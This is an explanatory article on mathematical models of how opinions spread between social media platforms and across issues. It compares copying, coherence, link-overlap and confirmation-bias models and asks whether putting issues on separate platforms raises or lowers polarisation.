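Opinions could also line up for reasons other than overlapping arguments, such as shared demographics. If young city dwellers mostly talk to each other, they may come to share views on both migration and transgender rights even if no argument connects the two. If so, the correlation should be much weaker among people of the same age, place and background.

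Cues from political parties are another possible cause. Voters who trust a party may adopt its whole programme, so their opinions line up on issues that politicians have bundled together. Causation can also run the other way, when voters move to the party that already matches their views. If cues matter, opinions should shift after a party changes its position, even if people's contacts and the arguments they hear stay the same. Baumann and colleagues left out questions about parties and candidates, but this does not remove the parties' influence from the remaining answers.

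Fritz Heider, a psychologist, proposed the idea of cognitive balance, which concerns relationships instead of arguments. People are uncomfortable when they agree with someone they dislike or disagree with a friend. If Ana and Cara fall out over taxes, Cara's support for migration may become a reason for Ana to oppose it. This can align any two issues, but only if people move away from their opponents' views. Parsegov and colleagues point out that experiments have found such reactions only under special conditions and have not shown that they matter in larger networks.

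These mechanisms can also operate together, and a correlation of 0.45 between opinions on a border wall and on bathrooms is compatible with all of them.

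## How does opinion spread from one platform to another?

Suppose Ana turns against migration after reading about it on platform A. If people on platform B also discuss migration, she may argue against it there too. This is cross-platform copying, where one person carries an opinion on one issue between platforms. If platform B is only about taxes, her new view of migration may still change her view of taxes, and she may then argue for that view on platform B. This is cross-issue coupling. A change that blocks one route may not affect the other.

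### Two platforms that favour opposite answers

*Opinion competition dynamics on multiplex networks* (Amato, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2017) models cross-platform copying. The two layers of its network carry the same question, with the same two answers, A and B. Each agent holds an opinion on each layer, and the two can differ, for example when someone supports a policy among friends but opposes it among colleagues.

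The researchers adapted a model of competition between languages that Abrams and Strogatz proposed in 2003. In that model each language has a prestige, which makes it more or less attractive however many people speak it. Here answer A has prestige S on a layer and answer B has 1 − S. Layer 1 favours A, with S between 0.5 and 1, and layer 2 favours B, with S between 0 and 0.5. When an agent reconsiders its opinion on one layer, it switches with probability

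P(B → A) = (1 − γ) S n_A + γ c_A

P(A → B) = (1 − γ)(1 − S) n_B + γ c_B

Here n_A is the share of the agent's neighbours on that layer who hold A, and c_A is 1 if the agent itself holds A on the other layer and 0 otherwise. The terms n_B and c_B are defined the same way for B. The copying strength, γ, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose γ is 0.3 and Ana holds B on layer 1, where S is 0.7 and 60% of her neighbours hold A. If she also holds B on layer 2, she switches to A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29. If she holds A on layer 2, the probability rises to 0.59.

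With γ = 0, the layers are independent, and each reaches consensus on the answer it favours. With γ = 1, agents copy only themselves, so nobody influences anybody else. Between these extremes, both answers can survive on both layers. The table shows the result of the equations for a very large population in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with S at 0.7 on layer 1 and 0.3 on layer 2:

| Copying strength (γ) | Share holding A on layer 1 | Share holding A on layer 2 |
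|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 49% |

Copying therefore makes the two platforms more alike and each of them more divided. At γ = 0.8 the platforms barely differ, but about half the users on each disagree with the rest.

### When one platform wins

Both answers survive here because the two layers have equally strong preferences. If one preference is stronger, enough copying lets that layer's answer take over both. Let d₁ be the gap between the prestige of A and B on layer 1, and d₂ the gap between B and A on layer 2. The condition that Amato and colleagues derived for coexistence can then be written as

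|1/d₁ − 1/d₂| < (1 − γ)/γ

Some examples:

| Gap on layer 1 (d₁) | Gap on layer 2 (d₂) | Both answers survive if γ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

The second and fourth rows have the same difference between the gaps but very different outcomes. A platform with a weak preference easily switches to the other platform's answer, because few of its users would return to its favoured answer after bringing in the other one. When both platforms have a strong preference, they can exchange a lot of opinion before either switches.

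Coexistence also weakens gradually as γ approaches the limit. With gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 and γ = 0.2, both answers survive in the equations, but only about 5% of agents hold A on layer 1 and about 1% on layer 2.

### Why finite populations still reach consensus

In the coexistence state, individual agents keep switching while the shares stay about the same. In a finite population, however, chance eventually removes one answer from both layers, as in the voter model. Battiston and colleagues call coexistence stable, which is strictly true only for an infinite population. Simulations by Amato and colleagues with 500 and 1,000 agents, using the gaps of 0.2 and 0.8, stayed near the predicted shares for a while and then ended in consensus on B.

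The time this takes is easiest to study when neither answer is favoured on either layer. In simulations with up to 10,000 agents per layer, the characteristic time to consensus was

τ = 2N/(1 − γ)

where N is the number of agents. Consensus takes four times as long at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.2, because agents who mostly copy themselves rarely learn what anyone else thinks. The formula doesn't cover γ = 0, when separate layers can settle on different answers. Doubling the population also doubles the time, so on a platform with millions of users the temporary coexistence could outlast the issue itself.

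In networks of 2,000 agents with six neighbours each on average, Amato and colleagues found that edge overlap between platforms creates "coherent islands", groups of linked agents who hold the same opinion on both platforms. The members support each other on both, so copying between platforms brings in no dissent. With strong copying, an island sometimes grew to include everyone. Giving the same agents many links on both platforms had no significant effect unless the links themselves overlapped.

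A person's two opinions can also be one they declare and one they keep private. In a model by Gastner and colleagues that Battiston and colleagues describe, agents influence each other only through their declared opinions. They sometimes change their declared opinion to match their private one, or the reverse. Hypocrisy, meaning a mismatch between the two, slows consensus in this model, and slows it more in larger populations.

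### When the layers have different members

Opinion can also cross between layers that share no members, if people on one have contacts on the other. Alvarez-Zuzek, La Rocca and colleagues (2016), in *Competing dynamical processes on two interacting networks*, simulated a society and a Congress that disagree about a law on same-sex marriage. All citizens start in favour and all members of Congress against. Each person has five neighbours in their own group and one contact in the other.

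In one model, citizens hold moderate or extreme opinions, and like-minded neighbours make them more extreme. A member of Congress changes sides with a probability equal to the share of opposing contacts raised to a power β. If three of a member's six contacts disagree, the probability is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 2. When citizens reinforced each other's opinions only weakly, both opinions survived if β was below about 0.86. Above that, everyone ended up with the same opinion, which was society's at moderate values of β and Congress's at high values.

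The side that is harder to persuade wins, even though both groups are the same size and the contacts between them are mutual. Reinforcement among citizens makes them harder to persuade too, but Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues found that it has to grow exponentially to offset a steady rise in β. In the copying model, a platform's advantage comes from the attractiveness of its favoured answer, whereas in this model neither answer is more attractive and the advantage comes from how people respond to disagreement.

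### A wish for coherence

The second route needs two issues. In *Interplay between consensus and coherence in a model of interacting opinions*, each layer carries one issue, and each agent is for (+1) or against (−1) it. Three things act on an agent's opinion: its neighbours on that layer, the media, and its wish to hold opinions that fit together. With two issues, the total pressure on agent i's opinion about one of them is

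f_i = Σ_j a_ij s_j + h + g χ_i s_i′

The sum adds the opinions of the agent's neighbours on that layer, and h is the media force described earlier. The last term contains the agent's opinion on the other issue, s_i′, the general importance of coherence, g, and the agent's wish for coherence, χ_i, which lies between −1 and 1. A negative χ_i means that the agent thinks support for one issue goes with opposition to the other. The full model has a parameter for openness to social pressure, which the researchers set to 1. Without noise, agents change any opinion that conflicts with the sign of f.

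In this model, an agent's own opinion on one issue affects their opinion on another, whereas in the Baumann model a contact's arguments on one issue can directly affect an agent's view on another. Suppose Ana supports higher taxes and opposes migration. Her three neighbours on the migration layer all oppose it, and the media force there is −3. If χ is 1, the pressure on her opinion is −3 − 3 + g, so she starts to support migration only when g exceeds 6. If one of her neighbours has four links and his other contacts still oppose migration, her switch lowers his threshold from 7 to 5, so he switches too.

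### Sudden jumps that are hard to undo

The researchers simulated two unrelated scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links and agents have six neighbours on average. All agents started in favour of issue 1 and against issue 2, and media forces pushed in the same directions. The importance of coherence, g, rose slowly and then fell.

When every agent had a χ of 1, coherence did not spread gradually. All agents kept their conflicting opinions until g reached a threshold, and then the whole population became coherent at once. On the way back down, the population remained coherent well below that threshold. This dependence on the past is hysteresis. The simulations fit the formula

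g± = ±⟨k⟩/2 − sign(h₁h₂) × min(|h₁|, |h₂|)

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours. With media forces of 5 and −3, the jump up comes at g = 6 and the jump down at g = 0. The agents with the fewest links explain both numbers. In these networks they have three neighbours, so they need a g of 6 to go against their neighbours and the media together, as Ana did. On the way down, their neighbours support the new opinion, and those three neighbours alone can offset the media force of −3.

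The stronger media force decides the result. With forces of 5 and −3, everyone ends up in favour of both issues, even though the media on issue 2 still argue against it. With forces of equal strength and opposite sign, all agents become coherent, but about half favour both issues and the other half oppose both. This is polarisation with complete issue alignment, but it requires exactly equal forces.

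The two routes therefore respond differently to weak connections. A copying strength of only 0.02 puts 5% of agents on the less favoured side of each platform. In the coherence model, a weak connection has no effect because neighbours and the media outweigh it. This threshold exists partly because the model uses yes-or-no opinions without noise. When opinions are numbers, as in the fish and salmon example, even a weak connection moves them a little.

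### People who differ in their wish for coherence

People probably don't all care equally about holding consistent views, so *Interplay between consensus and coherence in a model of interacting opinions* compares several populations. When half of the agents have a χ of 1 and half have 0.5, the half with 0.5, who care less about consistency, need a g twice as large to resist the same pressure. The population still becomes coherent, but no longer all at once.

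A coherent population can now also settle on partial consensus, with a majority and a minority on each issue, when the two media forces are strong and nearly equal. Spreading χ evenly between 0 and 1 widens the range of media forces that lead to partial consensus. When χ is spread between −1 and 1, the majority on issue 2 changes smoothly with the media force on that issue.

In this last population, half of the agents think the two issues go together and half think they conflict, so every agent can be coherent by its own standard even though the two issues show little alignment across the population. The wish for coherence produces alignment only if people agree on what is coherent. The model assumes this agreement, so it doesn't explain why, for example, support for higher taxes should go with support for migration rather than opposition to it.

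The researchers also added noise, so that agents sometimes act against the total pressure on them. With media forces of 10 and −5, the jump and the hysteresis survived up to a noise level of about 10, so the jump does not require perfectly predictable agents. At that level, an agent whose only pressure comes from six unanimous neighbours goes against them about 30% of the time. At a noise level of 20, the change was gradual instead of a jump.

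### Opinions that make people easier to persuade

A person's opinion on one issue might also affect their opinion on another only by changing how easily others can persuade them. Kluge and Kuehn (2026) studied this case in *Symmetry-Breaking and Hysteresis in a Duplex Voter Model*. Agents are again in one of two states, A or B, on each of two layers. Each neighbour in state A persuades an agent to adopt A at rate α, and each neighbour in state B persuades an agent to adopt B at rate 1. If the agent already holds B on the other layer, the rate for B becomes 1 + δ. Holding B on one layer therefore makes an agent easier to persuade to B on the other if δ is positive, and harder if δ is negative.

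Suppose B stands for distrust of experts, the layers are vaccines and climate policy, and δ is 0.5. Ana distrusts experts on vaccines but trusts them on climate. If two of her neighbours on the climate layer distrust experts, she adopts their opinion at a rate of 3 instead of 2. If none of them do, she keeps trusting climate experts. In the copying and coherence models, by contrast, one person can introduce an opinion that nobody on the other layer holds.

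Without noise, the equations give four possible outcomes:

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α above both 1 and 1 + δ | A wins on both layers |
| α below both 1 and 1 + δ | B wins on both layers |
| α between 1 and 1 + δ, with δ positive | A or B wins on both layers, depending on the start |
| α between 1 + δ and 1, with δ negative | B wins on one layer and A on the other |

In the third case, the starting shares decide the result. With α = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, and B equally common on both platforms at the start, B wins if its starting share is above (α − 1)/δ, or 40%, and disappears if it is below. On a single platform B would always lose, because A is more persuasive. In the fourth case, two platforms that follow identical rules end up with opposite opinions. In the copying model, by contrast, the platforms stay different only because each favours its own answer.

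Adding random changes of opinion makes hysteresis harder to produce. According to the equations, hysteresis is possible only if δ is above 8ε/k, where ε is the rate of such changes and k is the average number of neighbours. Kluge and Kuehn simulated 5,000 agents on two independent random networks with k = 5 and ε = 0.1, which puts this threshold at 0.16. For each setting they started one run with 1% of agents in state B and another with 99%. The region of settings where the two runs ended in substantially different states broadly matched the equations, though one of its edges was clearly in the wrong place. Networks with a few very well-connected agents gave similar results.

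The hysteresis disappeared when the two layers were the same square grid of 1,024 agents. The equations assume that an agent's neighbours are independent of each other and that the layers are independent too. Neither is true on identical grids. Kluge and Kuehn attribute the disappearance to both violations, but the simulation introduced them together, so it doesn't show which matters more. Real social networks have overlapping layers and many mutual friends, so results for independent random networks may not apply to them.

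### Friends who meet on both layers

Opinions can also become connected through overlap between layers. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Link overlap influences opinion dynamics on multiplex networks of Ashkin-Teller spins*, use the example of voting for a city council and for a national parliament, each with its own network of influence. In each election, linked agents tend to vote alike, as in the coherence model. But agents who are linked on both layers also tend to be alike in whether they vote for the same party both times or split their votes. If Ana votes for one party both times and Ben, who is linked to her on both layers, splits his vote, this pull makes Ben more likely to vote for one party both times, whichever party that is.

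The ratio x compares the strength of this extra pull with the ordinary pull on each vote. When there is a lot of noise, votes are random. The result of lowering the noise depends on x, and the table gives examples for one kind of network with a few very well-connected agents:

| Relative strength of the extra pull (x) | As noise falls |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | A majority forms gradually |
| 1.8 | A majority forms abruptly |
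| 2.3 | People's two votes start to match without a majority, and then a majority forms abruptly |
| 2.6 | People's two votes start to match without a majority, and then a majority forms gradually |

In the state with matching votes but no majority, most agents vote for the same party in both elections, but the parties are tied in each. An agent's vote in one election therefore predicts their vote in the other, even though agents have no built-in preference for consistency. Increasing this matching requires more overlap or a stronger pull between friends.

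This is weaker evidence for the effect of overlap than it may seem. Kim and colleagues apply the extra pull only to pairs linked on both layers, so without overlap the layers are independent by construction. Swapping the two answers in one election also leaves the equations unchanged, so they allow a population of vote-splitters just as easily as one of loyal party voters. The model shows how a habit of combining opinions can spread through friends, but that habit could be either vote-splitting or party loyalty.

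### Evidence from neighbours and sources

In the framework by Abedinzadeh and Akyol, people use what their neighbours think about one issue as evidence about another. An agent's new opinion on issue l is

x_l(t+1) = α (Σ_j λ_lj m_j + Σ_k b_k y_kl) + (1 − α − α Σ_k b_k) s_l

Here m_j is the average opinion of the agent's neighbours on issue j, and λ_lj is the weight the agent gives m_j when thinking about issue l. The weights λ_lj add up to 1 for each issue. The agent's openness to influence is α, and its fixed innate opinion is s_l. Information source k has a fixed opinion y_kl and a weight b_k. Sources closer to the agent's own views get more weight, which represents confirmation bias.

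Suppose Ana's neighbours average 0.2 on cannabis use and 0.8 on alcohol, and her innate position on cannabis is 0.1. Her α is 0.8, and a source at 0 on cannabis has a weight of 0.1. If she considers only cannabis, she moves to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.17. If she gives 30% of the weight to her neighbours' average on alcohol, the combined average is 0.38 and she moves to about 0.32. Each issue can have its own network, so drinkers can influence her view of cannabis even if she never discusses it with them.

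Abedinzadeh and Akyol applied the model to 41 young women from the Teenage Friends and Lifestyle Study, using the same friendship network for sport, alcohol, smoking and cannabis. The last three are scored from 0 (no use) to 1 (regular use). They calculated which positions a source should take to reduce cannabis use as much as possible.

| Who hears the source | Best position on alcohol | Best position on smoking | Change in cannabis use |
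|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | +13.5% |
| Everyone, without confirmation bias | 0 | 0 | −39.9% |
| Everyone, with confirmation bias | 0.26 | 0 | −23.6% |
| Four people, with confirmation bias | 0.64 | 0.57 | −8.9% |

The best source always opposes cannabis completely. When its audience has confirmation bias, the best source also accepts some drinking, because that puts it closer to the audience and gives it more influence on cannabis too.

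The percentages are only illustrative, as Abedinzadeh and Akyol point out. They chose the parameters by rules of thumb, and the best group of four is only the best their search found. They also used the same network on all four layers, so they tested the connections between issues but not the effect of having different contacts on different platforms.

This model has no hysteresis under the conditions in which it is proved to converge. Opinions settle in the same place wherever they start, because innate opinions keep pulling people back and sources lose influence only gradually as their opinions get further from a person's own. A temporary campaign would therefore have no lasting effect, whereas in the coherence model it could change the population's opinions permanently. The proof would not apply if people had bounded confidence, ignoring sources whose opinions were too far from their own.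 In an example with three agents, opinions then cycled forever when the bound was intermediate.

### What would block each route

Both routes depend on people who are active in both places, or at least on contacts between the two groups. In the voter model, a few shared users are enough to produce consensus eventually, though they can delay it for a very long time. In the coherence model and the three that follow it, every agent is on every layer, so these models don't show how many shared users are needed for cross-issue coupling.

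Copying also requires both platforms to host the same issue. If platform B has no discussion of migration, for example because moderators removed it, Ana cannot spread her view of migration there. But that view may have changed her view of taxes, which she can still bring to platform B. This indirect spread stops only if people see no connection between migration and taxes, or if their neighbours on platform B outweigh the effect of that connection.

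People can also weaken copying between platforms by behaving differently in front of different audiences, for example by using a pseudonym on one platform. This lowers γ and lets each platform return to its favoured answer if some users there still hold it. Coupling inside a person's head doesn't depend on which name they post under. It is also harder to reverse in the coherence model, where, with media forces of 5 and −3, the population stays coherent until people stop caring about coherence altogether.

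## Does putting issues on separate platforms raise or lower polarisation?

Moving discussion of taxes and migration from one shared platform to a separate platform for each issue could change disagreement (the spread of opinions on one issue), extremity (how far opinions lie from neutral, in either direction) and issue alignment. One of these can be high while another is low. If everyone strongly supports higher taxes, for example, opinions are extreme but people don't disagree.

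Putting issues on separate platforms raised disagreement and lowered alignment in both the example of four people on two platforms and the layered Axelrod model. But moderates can't become extremists in either model. To study extremity, we need a model in which like-minded people reinforce each other's views.

### A calculation with two issues

The following illustration builds on the equation by Baumann and colleagues. It assumes that homophily is so strong that agents meet only people with the same opinions. If x is an agent's opinion on taxes and y its opinion on migration, then

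dx/dt = −x + g tanh(x + c y)

dy/dt = −y + g tanh(y + c x)

Here g is the strength of contact multiplied by the controversialness of the issues, and c is the spillover between them, from 0 (none) to 1. For simplicity, controversialness is 1. Near neutrality, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so the sum and difference of the two opinions follow simple rules:

d(x + y)/dt = (g(1 + c) − 1)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = (g(1 − c) − 1)(x − y)

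The sum measures how far an agent is on the same side of both issues, and the difference measures how far it is on opposite sides. Matching opinions therefore grow if g(1 + c) is above 1, and opposed opinions grow if g(1 − c) is above 1.

With g = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the two values are 1.17 and 0.63, so only matching opinions grow. If Ana starts at 0.1 on taxes and neutral on migration, after 5 units of time she is at about 0.12 on taxes and 0.11 on migration. If separate platforms remove the spillover, both values become 0.9 and opinions on both issues shrink toward neutral. Ana's opinion on taxes falls to 0.06 in the same time, and she stays neutral on migration. In this case, separation lowers extremity and disagreement, and prevents alignment.

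With g = 1.5, the values are 1.95 and 1.05 with spillover and 1.5 without it, so each issue polarises either way. Opposed opinions on the two issues also grow at first. By the stability test in *Ideological polarization in static networks*, they last only if g(1 + c) is below cosh²(x(1 − c)), where x is the size of the opinion at which they would settle. Here g(1 + c) is 1.95 and the limit is 1.16, so people with mixed views drift into one of the two matching camps. Mixed camps survive only if c is below about 0.2. Separating the issues lets them survive, but it reduces extremity by only about 10%.

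If people have already sorted into two aligned camps before the issues separate, removing the spillover doesn't mix them again. At g = 1.5, both camps remain, slightly closer to neutral, and the correlation stays at 1. At g = 0.9, opinions on both issues fade towards neutral together, so people remain perfectly aligned even when they barely disagree. Separation is therefore better at preventing alignment than at undoing it. It also isn't necessary for keeping alignment low. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) reports strong polarisation on single topics with little alignment between them on one platform.

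### Spillover in conversation or in the head

Separate platforms remove spillover only if it depends on both issues coming up in the same conversation. In the equation above, a contact's opinions on the two issues combine into one signal before they reach the listener. For example, Ben might argue that migration strains public services and that taxes must therefore rise. If he can't mention migration on the taxes platform, he can't make that argument there.

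But Ana can also make the connection herself. She might hear about migration from Ben on one platform, and then think differently about taxes when she hears about them from Cara on another. The model by Abedinzadeh and Akyol works this way, even if each issue has its own network. In the illustration, each issue then adds its own input:

dx/dt = −x + g tanh(x) + g c tanh(y)

dy/dt = −y + g tanh(y) + g c tanh(x)

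Near neutrality, the inputs to x still add up to g(x + c y), so matching opinions grow if g(1 + c) is above 1. Putting the issues on separate platforms doesn't change this threshold.

The two versions also agree far from neutrality. In the conversation version, let X = x + c y be the combined signal on taxes and Y = y + c x the one on migration. Multiplying the equation for y by c and adding it to the equation for x gives

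dX/dt = −X + g tanh(X) + g c tanh(Y)

This is the head version with X and Y in place of x and y, so the same camps are stable in both. The aligned camps are 1 + c times as far from neutral in the head version, because the limit on a contact's influence applies to each issue separately. The table shows where people end up with c = 0.3 if their starting opinions are unrelated:

| Where spillover happens | g | One platform | Separate platforms |
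|---|---|---|---|
| In conversation | 0.9 | Two aligned camps, 0.56 from neutral | Everyone neutral |
| In conversation | 1.5 | Two aligned camps, 1.43 from neutral | Four camps, 1.29 from neutral |
| In the head | 0.9 | Two aligned camps, 0.73 from neutral | No change |
| In the head | 1.5 | Two aligned camps, 1.86 from neutral | No change |

If the camps are equally large, the distance from neutral measures both extremity and disagreement. When homophily is weak, everyone may become extreme on the same side, and the distance then measures only extremity.

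The table assumes that each issue keeps all of its contact when it moves. If both issues used to come up in every conversation and people don't spend more time online, separation halves g for each. At g = 1.5, this lowers g(1 + c) from 1.95 to 0.975, and polarisation fades on both issues even though people's opinions on one still affect their opinions on the other as strongly as before. If people spend more time online because there are two platforms, g could stay the same or rise.

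The effect of separation also depends on whether spillover adds to the influence on an issue or replaces some of it. In Abedinzadeh and Akyol's model, an agent that gives a share λ of its attention to the other issue has only 1 − λ left for the first. With that rule in the illustration, matching opinions grow if g > 1 and opposed ones grow if g(1 − 2λ) > 1. At g = 0.9, neither kind grows with or without spillover, so separating the issues does not prevent any extreme opinions. Under this rule, spillover can only make opposed opinions harder to sustain.

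Some mechanisms do require people to see each other's opinions on both issues. Starnini and colleagues describe a model by Huet and Deffuant in which two agents who disagree on the first issue push each other away on the second if their opinions on it are too close. For example, Ana and Cara might agree on migration, but Ana moves away from that shared view because she disagrees with Cara about taxes. If taxes and migration are on separate platforms with different contacts, Ana never learns that Cara agrees with her on migration, so she has no reason to move.

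### Whom people meet on a single-issue platform

Separating issues also changes people's contacts. Suppose a town has four equally large camps, one for each combination of views on taxes and migration, and Ana supports both. On a shared platform she chooses contacts by their opinions on both issues, and on a taxes platform by their opinion on taxes alone. Suppose also that she is nine times as likely to choose someone from her own camp as someone who differs on one issue. With a homophily strength of 3, as in Baumann and colleagues' main simulations, she is then about 2.8 times as likely to choose someone who differs on one issue as someone who differs on both.

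| | Contacts who oppose Ana on taxes | Contacts who oppose Ana on migration |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for both issues | 12% | 12% |
| Platform for taxes only | 10% | 50% |

People on the taxes platform can't see where they agree on migration, so Ana hears from slightly fewer people who disagree with her on taxes. She also loses the moderating effect of a second issue, which *Ideological polarization in static networks* found when the issues were unrelated.

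Separating unrelated issues should therefore raise extremity, while separating issues that are already aligned should change it less. Separation could also let unrelated splits on both issues last when homophily is between 1 and 1.145. As described earlier, the two camps on each separate platform need homophily of at least 1, while the four camps on a shared platform need at least 1.145.

The 50% in the table matters only if some people discuss migration on the taxes platform. Ana then hears as many opponents as supporters, which moderates her view in the reinforcement model.

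This source of mixed company disappears if people choose platforms by politics instead of by issue. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation*, simulated 500 users who choose between five platforms and learn which ones they find rewarding. Each user holds one of two fixed opinions. The reward combines approval from like-minded users with a taste for diversity, whose weight μ runs from 0 to 1:

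reward = (1 − μ) × approval + μ × diversity

Approval ranges from −1, when everyone on the platform disagrees with the user, to 1, when everyone agrees. Diversity is 1 on an evenly mixed platform and 0 on a uniform one. At μ = 0.6, each user gets 0.6 on an evenly mixed platform and 0.4 on a uniform one, yet users still end up on uniform platforms.

The reward formula may explain this. If 55% of a platform's users hold one opinion and 45% the other, approval is 0.1 for the majority and −0.1 for the minority, and diversity is 0.9. The majority's reward falls from 0.6 to 0.58, while the minority's falls to 0.5. Minority users are therefore more likely to leave, which makes the platform more lopsided. Segregation was the only stable outcome for μ between 0.5 and 0.64, even though users would have been better off together. For μ between 0.64 and 0.79, either segregation or a single large mixed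 platform was possible.

If the opinion in this model stands for a person's general politics, users meet few opponents on any issue, whichever platform they use. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* that real platforms can lean strongly to one side. In the reinforcement model, this sorting would keep alignment high and remove the moderating effect of opponents.

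### Judging people by one issue

A platform can also host many issues while its users judge each other mainly by one. *When minor issues matter* (Mintz, Simonson and colleagues, 2026) models agents with yes-or-no opinions on several issues, each weighted by importance. The similarity of two agents is the total weight of the issues on which they agree. When two agents discuss an issue, one copies the other's opinion if their similarity is above a threshold, and adopts the opposite opinion if it is below.

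With four issues, polarisation can occur only if the threshold lies between the combined weight of the two least important issues and that of the two most important. If the weights are 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, this range is 0.44 to 0.56. If one issue has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the range is 0.02 to 0.98. Polarisation here means two groups that disagree on every issue, so concentrating importance on one issue also makes alignment more likely.

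Putting each issue on its own platform has a different effect in this model, because opinions then change only at random. If agents can see only one issue, their similarity is either 1 or 0. Those who agree copy the opinion they already hold, and those who disagree adopt the opposite of the other's opinion, which is also the one they already hold. Disagreement stays at its starting level, and no alignment develops.

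Even a very minor issue can affect polarisation on a shared platform. In one simulation by Mintz and colleagues, three issues each had about a third of the weight, and the threshold for copying was 0.334. Two agents who agreed on only one issue had a similarity just below the threshold, so they pushed each other away, and the population polarised. The researchers then added a fourth issue with a weight of only 0.0017. Pairs who agreed on one major issue and the new one were now just above the threshold and began to copy each other. The population was no longer polarised and instead held a long-lasting mixture of all possible combinations of opinions.

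This depends on a threshold very close to a sum of weights, and on random changes that keep some variety in the population. Only two of the 14 possible orderings of four weights allowed such a mixture at intermediate thresholds. However, Mintz and colleagues found no case in which adding an issue made polarisation more likely. In their model, moving minor issues to other platforms therefore carries some risk of polarisation, but only in special cases.

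### A feed that reaches the whole platform

Many platforms also show users posts by people they don't follow. In De Bruyn and Rocha's model of a social network coupled to such an "explore" layer, opinions run from 0 to 1. When an active agent meets another whose opinion is within its confidence bound, it moves halfway towards that opinion, while the other agent's opinion stays the same. This one-way influence suits a feed, where a reader may change their mind without the writer knowing.

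Random exposure through this layer reduces the number of opinion clusters, unless a few users dominate the feed. Disagreement on an issue could therefore rise if the issue moves to a platform without random exposure.

Each user starts with one point of popularity and gains another whenever someone picks them from the feed. This alone didn't create enough inequality to change the number of large clusters much. De Bruyn and Rocha then added viral posts, each of which gives one user many points at once. If half of the 1,000 agents are active at each step and half of their contacts go through the feed, ordinary picks add about 250 points per step. One viral post per step, worth 800 points, then gives a single user about three quarters of all new popularity. Users who are already popular are the most likely to receive these points.

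Popular users pull others towards their own opinions. Anyone whose opinion is too far from the most popular user's to be influenced by it, or is closer to another popular user's, can end up in a separate camp. In 10,000 simulations with a confidence bound of 0.45, the most popular user often shifted the average opinion of the whole population. At bounds of 0.4 to 0.5, a split was less likely than at smaller bounds, and the camps were less equal in size. When 90% of contacts went through the feed, polarisation persisted over a wider range of bounds. The results were similar on a real network of 2,000 users of Hamsterster, a former social network for pet owners.

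The model has one issue and no homophily in the feed, so it can't show alignment between issues. If each issue had its own platform and feed, an agent's camp on each issue would depend on its starting opinion on that issue. Opinions could then split on both issues, but the two splits would be unrelated if the starting opinions were unrelated. On a shared platform where the confidence bound applied to both issues together, a popular user could pull the same followers on both, which would probably align the two splits.

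### If distant opinions repel

Random exposure reduces disagreement in De Bruyn and Rocha's model because people ignore views too far from their own. It can increase disagreement if those views push people away instead. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulated 200 agents who divide their attention between people nearby and a digital feed. When distant views did not push agents away, a feed that selected content without regard to opinion and took 20% to 30% of their attention reduced the number of opinion clusters from about seven to between three and four.

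In the main version, agents move towards opinions less than 0.3 from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything more distant. With 60% of attention on the feed, the outcome depended on how the platform chose its content:

| Feed | Variance of opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Ignores opinions | 0.98 |
| Favours opinions about 0.8 away | 0.89 |
| Favours similar opinions | 0.66 |

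A simplified version with two equal camps at +y and −y shows how this works. If λ is the share of attention on the feed, η the strength of repulsion and p the share of the feed that comes from the other camp, then

dy/dt = 2ληpy

In this model, hiding opponents delays polarisation but doesn't prevent it. A feed that ignores opinions has p = 0.5. With λ = 0.6 and η = 0.4, the camps then move from 0.6 to the ends of the scale in about 2 units of time. When the feed favours similar opinions, p starts at about 0.008 and falls as the camps separate, so the same move takes about 850 units.

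Araújo's model has a single issue, but it helps to interpret Ana's contacts on the taxes platform. Half of them oppose her on migration, as in a feed that ignores opinions. If migration comes up there, the discussion moderates her view on it when opponents attract each other and makes it more extreme when distant opponents repel each other.

Agents can still reach agreement if they occasionally repel each other. In Li's multilayer model, agents sometimes move apart at random, however close their opinions are. If they move a quarter of the distance towards or away from each other at each meeting, Li's condition for consensus is that more than 62.5% of meetings pull them together, provided the layers are well enough connected. In Araújo's model, by contrast, nothing pulls two camps back together once they are far enough apart, because distant agents never attract each other.

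The evidence on whether people shift away from opposing views, known as repulsion, is mixed. Araújo cites a field experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing liberal posts for a month, but other field experiments found less polarisation or no change. Analyses of how opinions and friendships change over time support repulsion, while laboratory experiments have found little sign of it.

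## Do real platforms host different issues?

A platform can specialise by issue if, for example, people discuss taxes mostly there and migration mostly elsewhere. It can also specialise by politics, with most of its users on the same side whatever they discuss. In a model, specialisation by issue means unequal issue shares, which give each issue its own influence network. Specialisation by politics changes who meets whom on every issue.

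The evidence on political specialisation is much better than the evidence on issues. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* that much of the research covers one platform at a time. This makes it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the users, the content or the platform's design.

### How many platforms people use

Platforms can expose someone to different influences on different issues only if that person uses more than one. Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they ever use. YouTube came first with 84%, followed by Facebook with 70%. About half used Instagram, 37% used TikTok and 18% used X, formerly Twitter. The figures for all 11 platforms add up to 397%, so the average adult uses about four of them.

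The largest platforms must share many users. Since 84% of adults use YouTube and 70% use Facebook, at least 54% use both, which is at least 77% of Facebook's users. In the voter model with partly shared layers, consensus took longest when very few agents were in both layers, which is clearly not the case for these two platforms.

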